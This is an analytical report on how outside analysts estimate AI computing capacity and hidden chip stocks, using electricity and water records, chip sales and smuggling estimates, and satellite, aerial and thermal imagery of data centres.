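Shared meters also make it hard to isolate a data centre's electricity use. A military base may buy all its power through one or two meters, so the bill combines a data centre with barracks, workshops and offices. At a commercial site, one meter may cover several tenants. In either case, an increase in the total could come from any user on the meter. A constant load through the night may suggest computing equipment, but it is better evidence that a data centre exists than of how large it is.

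Water records are becoming less useful as cooling methods change. Martinez reports that Google has committed to air-cooled, closed-loop systems for its new data centres. These recirculate water and lose very little, so a site could draw hundreds of megawatts and still have a small water bill. A low bill is therefore weak evidence of a small data centre unless the type of cooling is known.

Even an accurate electricity bill is consistent with a wide range of computing capacities. Suppose a data centre uses 73,000 megawatt-hours in a month of 730 hours, an average of 100 megawatts. If the average draw is 60–80% of capacity, the site has 125 to 167 megawatts of facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 89 to 139 megawatts of IT power. That range corresponds to anywhere from about 62,000 H100-equivalents, at the 690 per megawatt typical of an H100 site, to about 164,000, at the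 1,180 per megawatt of Colossus 2.

The highest demand on the bill would narrow this range, because it sets a minimum for the capacity that was operating that month. That figure would still leave out servers that were switched off, halls awaiting equipment or a second building without power. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which chips are inside, and electricity and water meters can't show that.

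## What chip production and shipment data show

Analysts can use sales data to estimate how many AI chips of each type manufacturers have sold and roughly which companies bought them, though the data rarely show where the chips went. These estimates cover most of the world's supply, so they also put an upper limit on how much computing anyone could have hidden.

### Why chips are easier to count than buildings

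An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which hold the data. A manufacturer joins them on a base full of tiny wires, a step called advanced packaging. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then build the finished chips into servers.

Very few companies can do the early steps of making AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging that leading AI chips need. They name only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although China's CXMT has started to produce some. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, argue that this concentration makes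 it feasible to monitor production. In their view, nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex.

Outside analysts can't inspect chip factories, but the industry is concentrated enough that a few companies' accounts cover most of the market. Analysts can also check sales estimates against the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make them. A sales estimate that would require more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the industry could produce must be wrong.

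### How analysts turn revenue into chips

To estimate how many AI chips Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports every quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price.

Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch calculates that Nvidia had earned about $126 billion by October 2025 from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, excluding the versions made for China. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia does not publish its prices, and the press and analysts have reported H100 prices from about $20,000 to $40,000.

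In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. His figures provide a rare check on Epoch's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch had raised its assumed Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figure, so the Blackwell estimate, about 15% too low, is a fairer indication of the method's accuracy than the Hopper one.

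Other makers disclose less. For Google's chips, called TPUs, Epoch AI combines the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, with an estimate of what each chip costs to make. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon's Trainium2 chips and on outside analysts for Huawei's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most of its 90% ranges is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon figures.

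Two revisions show how wrong the less certain estimates can be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Epoch cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after a disclosure by Amazon. Epoch had inferred the higher number from one large data-centre project and had given no error range. In January, it raised its estimate of Google's TPU computing capacity by 36% because it had concluded that Google was switching to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5%.

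Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months on average to go from sale to operation. The total leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

These totals go out of date quickly. In a later study, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia alone would ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the world's stock has probably more than doubled in a year.

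### Who owns the chips

Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the customers using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For most of 2025, it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. It assumes that Google and Amazon kept all the chips they designed themselves. According to Epoch AI, the five companies own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, counting every type of chip.

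CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, has better figures because it disclosed its chips and power together when it went public. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1.47 kilowatts per chip. That nearly matches the 1.45 kilowatts derived from the H100's server specifications. The match supports the usual conversion from IT power to chips if CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power, as Epoch AI assumes.

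Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's ownership database to account for the world's stock. Of 20.2 million "chips", Epoch had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

The paper's figures are labelled as chips but are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The total can't confirm this, because the quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 happens to add up to roughly 21 million physical chips. The evidence comes from the Chinese figure of 1.12 million. In the same table, Huawei's chips and the ones Nvidia designed for China come to about 3 million chips but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents. The distinction matters because a million H100-equivalents could be a million H100s or only about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

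### How large a hidden stock could be

The number of chips produced limits how many a secret data centre can hold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips outside the 15.7 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Even if this limit is right, it allows a very large site. A million H100-equivalents is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2 and would need roughly 850 to 1,450 megawatts of IT power, depending on the chips.

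The million figure is also a judgement, because it comes without a list of the owners who would account for the other 3.5 million. Much of that capacity probably has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses and research laboratories among the other owners. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

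A small accounting mistake can produce an error as large as the whole unexplained stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a mistake from April 2026, in which Epoch failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Sales data also don't show whether a chip is in storage, in transit or running at a secret site. The gap between the 20 million H100-equivalents sold and the 16 million thought to be running is 4 million, almost as large as the 4.5 million not traced to a company. Nvidia had another $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership figures. A chip resold privately may still count towards its first owner's total.

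The most serious weakness is that an analyst can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. If Amazon or Microsoft filled a classified facility for the US government, those chips would be counted in the 15.7 million. The limit of a million therefore applies only to hidden sites whose owners are also unknown. To find the other hidden sites, an outsider would have to match each company's chips to its data centres, but public databases cover only a minority of the world's capacity.

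The limit also rises as production grows. A million was about 5% of the stock at the end of 2025. If analysts could not account for the same share a year later, the hidden stock could exceed 2 million.

### Chinese production

US export controls stop Chinese companies from legally buying the best American chips, so China's stock combines domestic chips, weaker American ones and smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

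Epoch based this estimate on the supply of memory, the scarcest component. It estimated that 750,000 chips would use a slower, more available type of memory, 430,000 would use stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. The total matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expected to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal. The match is encouraging, but Huawei's figure is a target rather than a count of finished chips.

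Estimates of past production have varied by a factor of two. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Six months later, Epoch AI's table put the number at 400,000. In a note to the table, Epoch warns readers not to take its error ranges for Huawei too literally, because it has no revenue model for the company.

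Foreign production makes the count harder still. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend logic dies for shell companies linked to Huawei after export controls took effect. That would be enough to make about a million of Huawei's later 910C chips, which use two dies each. An estimate based only on the capacity of Chinese factories would have missed all of these dies.

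### Smuggling into China

The most detailed recent estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and once from evidence of chips on sale in China, then combined the results.

| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From evidence of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
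| From evidence of resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch's estimate of diverted chips starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed, appears to have fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

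The second adjustment is mostly guesswork. Epoch assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the diversion, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Journalists' interviews with sellers suggested a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Other estimates are similar, but they share methods and data. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended their work and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used part of their model for its resale estimate. An error in the original assumptions could affect all three.

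Smuggled chips probably provide a large share of China's computing capacity. CNAS (2025) estimated that they made up 1–40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly a third of China's total stock by the end of 2025.

Chips smuggled into China probably make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents that belong to "other" owners, because smugglers seem to get most of their supply through server makers and small cloud companies. Part of the unexplained stock is therefore likely to be in China. The smuggled chips may be largely spread across many buyers, since one seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

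### Customs records and official totals

Customs records are a poor check on these estimates because they classify goods by tariff code, and the codes for computers and their parts do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Smugglers can also misdeclare goods. Company accounts can mislead too. Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in fiscal 2025 to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. Treating billing addresses as destinations would therefore greatly overstate the number of chips in Singapore.

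Import figures are more useful alongside a count of the chips on site. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its data centres. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI thinks it possible that Megaspeed diverted none.

Legal imports may also grow. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Epoch AI found that none had shipped by the end of January 2026.

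The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. In mid-2025 the industry ministry reported 788 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity, but the number of chips this represents depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 788 exaflops at that precision would equal about 800,000 H100s. On ordinary 32-bit numbers an H100 can do only 67 trillion, so the total would equal nearly 12 million H100s, more than half of all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

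Sales data make the 32-bit reading very implausible. The 16-bit reading is close to the 820,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, which covers Huawei chips and China-specific Nvidia chips up to June 2025. The match could be partly luck, because the ministry counts installed capacity and may include older chips or chips from smaller Chinese makers, while the 820,000 leaves out smuggled chips. Other official figures are even harder to compare. For example, China's target of 300 exaflops for 2025 combined AI computing with ordinary computing.

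Neither source includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so even an accurate count of chips in China can understate how much computing power Chinese developers can use.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

China's mixture of chips also makes it risky to estimate a site's computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI credits Google's Omaha site with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 on 170 megawatts. Omaha would therefore have about 840 per megawatt, nearly 1.8 times Horinger's 480. If both power figures are for the whole facility, less efficient cooling at Horinger could explain some of the gap. But after adjusting for Epoch's default peak PUEs for the two companies, Omaha would still have about 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power.

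Most of the difference probably comes from the chips. The table uses the computing and power figures in the sales data from Epoch AI.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Maximum chip power | H100-equivalents per megawatt of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 W | 790 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 W | 1,430 |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0.15 | 400 W | 370 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 W | 2,110 |
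| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 W | 1,800 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 380 W | 2,440 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 500 W | 1,350 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 W | 1,100 |

The last column covers only the chips. Servers and networks add proportionally less power for newer Nvidia chips than for H100s. Epoch AI's figures work out to about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power for the B200, about 1,120 for the B300 and just under 700 for the H100.

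A Chinese data centre's capacity could depend heavily on whether its owner used legal chips such as H20s or smuggled chips such as B200s. For the same chip power, B200s provide nearly six times as many H100-equivalents.

Old ratios of computing capacity to power also become misleading as companies buy newer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts OpenAI's disclosed power into 103,000 H100-equivalents on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and 1.7 million on 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI's computing capacity per megawatt had therefore risen by about 70%. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would have given an estimate of just under 1 million H100-equivalents.

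H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, so they can also overstate or understate a chip's usefulness. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, cited by Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, while Epoch's conversion puts it at 77%. The H20 is more useful for answering users' requests than its rating suggests, because that work depends heavily on memory speed and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

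## What satellite, aerial and thermal images show

Outsiders can buy overhead images of a site without the owner's consent, whereas they can use utility records only if someone releases them. The images are usually the best public evidence of built capacity because they show which halls, cooling units and substations stood there on a particular day. Some also show signs that the site is running.

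### What each resolution reveals

The resolution of a satellite image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. At 10-metre resolution, each pixel records the average colour of a 10-by-10-metre square. Analysts call an image high-resolution if each pixel covers less than a metre of ground, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide by a trained imagery analyst.

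| Pixel size | Typical source | What an analyst can see at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 satellites, free | Cleared land, roads, large roofs |
| 50 cm | Paid satellite images | Generators, substations, cooling towers |
| 30 cm or less | The most detailed satellite images, photographs from aircraft | Individual fans on cooling units |
| 3.5 m, in emitted heat | SatVu's thermal satellites | Warm and cold groups of equipment |

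The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, and anyone can download the images. A data centre covering 100,000 square metres, the size planned for a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, fills about 1,000 pixels, so an analyst can see when builders clear the land and when the roof goes on. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres wide is too small to see in the images because it covers only about a quarter of a pixel.

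Epoch AI uses images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on each cooling unit. With 30-centimetre pixels, a cooling-tower fan can be about 18 pixels across. Fans on an air-cooled chiller are usually less than a metre wide, or about three pixels, so they are difficult to count even in very good satellite images.

Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent, detailed image of one site can cost several thousand. Google Earth shows many detailed images for free, but users cannot choose the dates. Analysts therefore tend to follow construction with Sentinel-2 and pay for a detailed image when they need to identify equipment. Clouds can delay both Sentinel-2 and commercial images.

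Aircraft fly lower than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but somebody has to commission the flight. Photographs from one such flight over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed more gas turbines than the company had permits for. Drones can get closer still and record video of moving fans.

### The features that mark a data centre

Data halls are large, flat-roofed and often white, but so are many warehouses. Epoch AI distinguishes them by looking for three features together:

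- Cooling equipment consists of rectangular units with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators are rows of container-like boxes beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation in the United States is usually an open grey lot with transformers and cables.

Generators have no large fans on top, which helps to distinguish them from chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

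The power and cooling equipment visible in images varies by country and company. Substations in China and the Emirates are often inside buildings, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and the power plant supplying a site may be miles away. Analysts can also overstate a data centre's power supply by counting a substation beside the data hall that serves a neighbouring factory.

Construction briefly exposes the inside of a building. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations could show how many rows of racks the designers planned, which would help analysts estimate capacity. This works only if a satellite happened to take a detailed picture before the roof went on.

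### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment has to remove the computers' heat, so its size indicates how much power they could draw. Epoch AI uses this relationship in its cooling model, which has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, because cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need different formulas.
2. Count the units and their fans, and measure the width of the fans and the floor space each unit takes up.
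3. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove, using a statistical relationship derived from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power.
5. Multiply IT power by peak PUE to get facility power.

The first four steps amount to this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

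The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch explains that cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE.

Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, at one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. The total is within 1% of the roughly 212 megawatts implied by the permit's water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At Google's default peak PUE of 1.2, this capacity would imply between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power.

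The close match supports the estimate of the towers' nominal size, but it doesn't show how much heat they remove in practice. The standard conversion from gallons to megawatts assumes the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit on each pass through a tower. If it cooled by only 4 degrees, the same flow would remove about 85 megawatts.

Epoch AI's profile *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each of the site's three buildings. An estimate based on the cooling formula alone would be more than twice as high, and the profile does not explain the difference. The water may cool by less than the standard amount, some towers may be spares, or Google may have left room for chips that draw more power.

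### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. It also compared the model's results with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those values. If the model gave 100 megawatts, the reference value would therefore be between about 85 and 130 megawatts.

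That range probably overstates the model's accuracy at new sites. The largest error was higher before Epoch tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations, and a model usually fits the cases used to tune it better than new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so a match does not prove that either figure is right.

Epoch's broader error estimate is a safer guide. Epoch found that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Judging by product specifications, estimates of cooling capacity could be off by up to a factor of two, because the same unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

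Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing dry air over coils, so the formula for cooling towers overestimated how much heat each fan could remove.

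The Fairwater mistake was easy to notice because the result was absurd. If the wrong formula had given a figure only 50% too high, the building's size might not have revealed the mistake. Permits, ground-level photographs or drone video can help catch such errors by identifying the equipment.

The model does not work on Amazon's standard data-centre buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch says such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. With Epoch's usual allowance for servers and networks, 30,000 Trainium2 chips would need about 26 megawatts of IT power, even though an estimate based on visible cooling would be close to zero. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but until then analysts need other evidence for Amazon's sites, such as permits and generator counts.

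### Checking construction at Ajman

Analysts can judge a data centre's construction progress more reliably than its power capacity, because construction follows a predictable order. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists used this sequence to check announcements by Khazna, an Emirati company building a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

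Khazna's first claim, that it had broken ground, was accurate. The company announced this on 15 October 2024, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it. A more detailed image taken a month later showed that a dark line in the first image was the start of a road.

The next claim does not fit the images. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. A fast crew might have put up the steel in the 18 days between, but images from late May and June make that unlikely, because they show builders still adding pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the foundation layer. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August, about four months after the announcement.

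The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but an investor who read the press release would have thought the project was much further along than it was.

The images also cast doubt on the original opening date. In October 2024, Khazna expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year later. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In November 2025 the roof was still unfinished, and Khazna had postponed completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026. That would be 26 months after the first announcement, which is much more typical.

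Ajman was a favourable case because the company had announced the project and plenty of free images covered it. The study compares only one construction project with its press releases, so it can't show how often announcements are wrong.

### Signs of operation at Horinger

A finished building usually looks almost the same in images after its computers start up, but cooling equipment can provide clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts used these clues at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, where builders started clearing land in October 2023.

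The first clue that a building is running is the motion of its cooling fans. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour and leaves coloured streaks. Epoch found these streaks on some of Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025 and, because the building was also structurally complete, judged that it was running.

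The second clue is water vapour. In March 2026, condensed vapour was visible above some of Building 1's towers, but none was visible above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over that building. Epoch concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. By May, construction was complete, the fans showed streaks and staff had parked outside, so Epoch counted the building as operational.

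| Date of the judgement | Buildings judged operational | Estimated IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 1 and 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 1, 4 and 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Moving fans are good evidence that a cooling system is on, but weaker evidence that a building is full of working computers, because an operator may test the cooling before the computers are running or run a few fans for a partly filled hall. A lack of visible vapour is even weaker evidence that a cooling tower is off, because vapour from a working tower is easiest to see in cold weather.

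Epoch therefore estimates the number of chips in use by multiplying the buildings' chip capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. This is a sensible correction for empty racks, but Huawei's buildings could be much fuller or emptier than the area's average.

Dates are also approximate, because sparse images can make a site appear to reach a milestone later than it did. Epoch had seven high-resolution images of Horinger by August 2026, or about one every five months since the land clearing. In another study, on how quickly companies build gigawatt-scale sites, Epoch warns that a facility may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time an update first shows it passing 1 gigawatt.

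Some entries in these timelines are forecasts rather than observations. For Horinger's Building 2, a local government reported a "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026. Epoch allowed three more months to install the servers and set an operating date of 22 December. At Omaha, Building 3 was almost complete in a May 2026 image, and Epoch assumed it would start by the end of June. That assumption adds 111,000 of the 199,000 H100-equivalents now listed for the site. An image of moving fans would help test it.

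### Late projects in the United States

Several companies sell this kind of monitoring for hundreds of sites at once. According to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*, the Financial Times used data from one such company, SynMax, to report on 16 April 2026 that almost 40% of US data-centre projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that major projects involving companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months.

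One example was a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The companies planned to deliver 1.4 gigawatts there in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed cleared land for six buildings and signs of construction on only one plot. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. If the ten buildings have equal capacity, one would provide about 140 megawatts. At a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, also linked to OpenAI, only one building was under construction.

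OpenAI, Oracle and the Milam County developer, SB Energy, all said their projects were on schedule. This could be true if their contracts set later dates than the announcements did, or if "delivery" meant handing over the first building. But they could not plausibly finish ten buildings in about eight months when construction had barely started on one. Construction executives also told the newspaper that they were short of electricians and pipe fitters.

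Tom's Hardware reports that the findings were checked against permits, company statements and interviews, but SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* advertises its analysis as "purely observation-based", with no permits or interviews. The newspaper may have done the extra checks itself. Showing that a project is late requires a promised date as well as an image, so the 40% depends on which promises SynMax compared with its images.

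The share of expected capacity that is under construction can depend on which announced projects are counted. Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected in 2026 were under construction. Responding to a claim based on Sightline's data, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) objected in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that many of the missing gigawatts came from speculative announcements that nobody should have expected in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival tracking service.

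One such project, Data City in Texas, was supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, with the first 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. Counting it as delayed capacity would treat a press release as a construction schedule. By contrast, SemiAnalysis had changed its end-of-2026 forecast for the largest cloud companies' own North American sites by only about 1% in six months.

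Both findings can be true. SynMax counts projects that are behind their promised dates, while SemiAnalysis forecasts megawatts and had already discounted many of those promises. A company can therefore miss its announced date without lowering SemiAnalysis's total. Customers cannot easily judge either firm's accuracy in advance, and both firms have a commercial interest in saying that other estimates are wrong.

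Knuhtsen and colleagues also show how chillers can reveal when a project is behind schedule. At the New Jersey site where Nebius is building 300 megawatts, the developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. By about October, the roof had enough chillers for only 25 megawatts. An executive had said in September that the full 50-megawatt building was about to be ready, but an image from 15 December showed workers still installing the next batch of chillers. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, several buildings had no chillers in late October 2025, so the company-wide target of 250 megawatts by the end of the year was out of reach.

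If a building designed around rooftop chillers doesn't have them yet, it cannot be running at full power. Installed chillers are weaker evidence that it is, because the building may still lack servers or electricity.

### Thermal images

Thermal cameras can help show whether a data centre is running because they record the heat that surfaces emit. SynMax flew a drone over a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland data centre, which had a reported start date of October 2025. Ordinary pictures showed cooling units across the roof, but thermal pictures showed that the units were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not running. The site is probably the New Jersey campus that Nebius is using.

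Satellites can take thermal images of places where nobody can fly a drone, but with much less detail. Free thermal images from the US Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres wide, so an entire data hall may cover only a few pixels. The British company SatVu offers 3.5-metre pixels, which are small enough to separate groups of chillers from a substation. A 5.5-metre fan would still be less than two pixels across.

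In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company claims that the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. It also claims that thermal images can show whether new phases are starting up as expected.

SatVu is making these claims about a product it sells. The basic idea is sound, since a transformer under load is warmer than one that is switched off. But SatVu published no meter readings with the image, so outsiders can't check how well the warm areas matched electricity use. A bitcoin mine would be a good place to test this, because its operators often switch machines off when power is expensive.

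The company also said the picture showed "near-real-time" activity, but the image probably came from an archive, because SatVu's first satellite failed in December 2023 and its second, HotSat-2, did not launch until 30 March 2026. Regular monitoring from orbit has been possible only since HotSat-2 began operating.

Estimating a site's power use from thermal images is harder than telling whether it is running. A thermal camera measures how hot a surface looks, but the amount of heat leaving the site also depends on how much air or water carries it away. An evaporative cooling tower can remove many megawatts of heat in moist air that is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. Sunshine, wind and roofing materials also affect how hot a surface looks. Night-time images taken over several months would be much more convincing than a single image, particularly if part of the site stayed cold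 throughout and could serve as a comparison.

### Whether images can measure computing capacity

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main reason was that analysts would struggle to work out the number and type of chips, or the power consumption. The federation agrees that cameras cannot see GPUs through a roof, but says images are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure, following construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

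Work since 2024 has reduced uncertainty about power more than uncertainty about chips. Suppose the cooling model gives 100 megawatts of IT power. An error factor of 1.4 puts the true figure between about 71 and 140 megawatts. The low end would provide about 34,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio of about 480 per megawatt, while the high end would provide about 169,000 with Nvidia B200s, at about 1,210 per megawatt. Uncertainty about the chips therefore widens a twofold range in power to a fivefold range in computing capacity.

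Pilz and Heim's argument therefore still applies to a site whose chips are unknown. It matters much less when sales records, company statements or export rules limit which chips the owner could have. Images alone can also show some things, such as whether a supposedly finished hall has a roof.

### Limits on the sale of images

All these methods require somebody to sell or release the images, and access to images of the Middle East became much less certain in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran attacked Israel and US bases in the Gulf in response. Planet Labs, a large American satellite company, began delaying its images of the region. In March it extended the delay from 96 hours to two weeks and applied it to the Gulf states as well as Iran, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*.

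On 4 April, Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the conflict region, including those taken since 9 March. The US government had asked all image providers to do this, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). Planet Labs would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, another large American provider, said the government had not contacted it, but under its own rules it was already limiting who could order or buy images of parts of the region.

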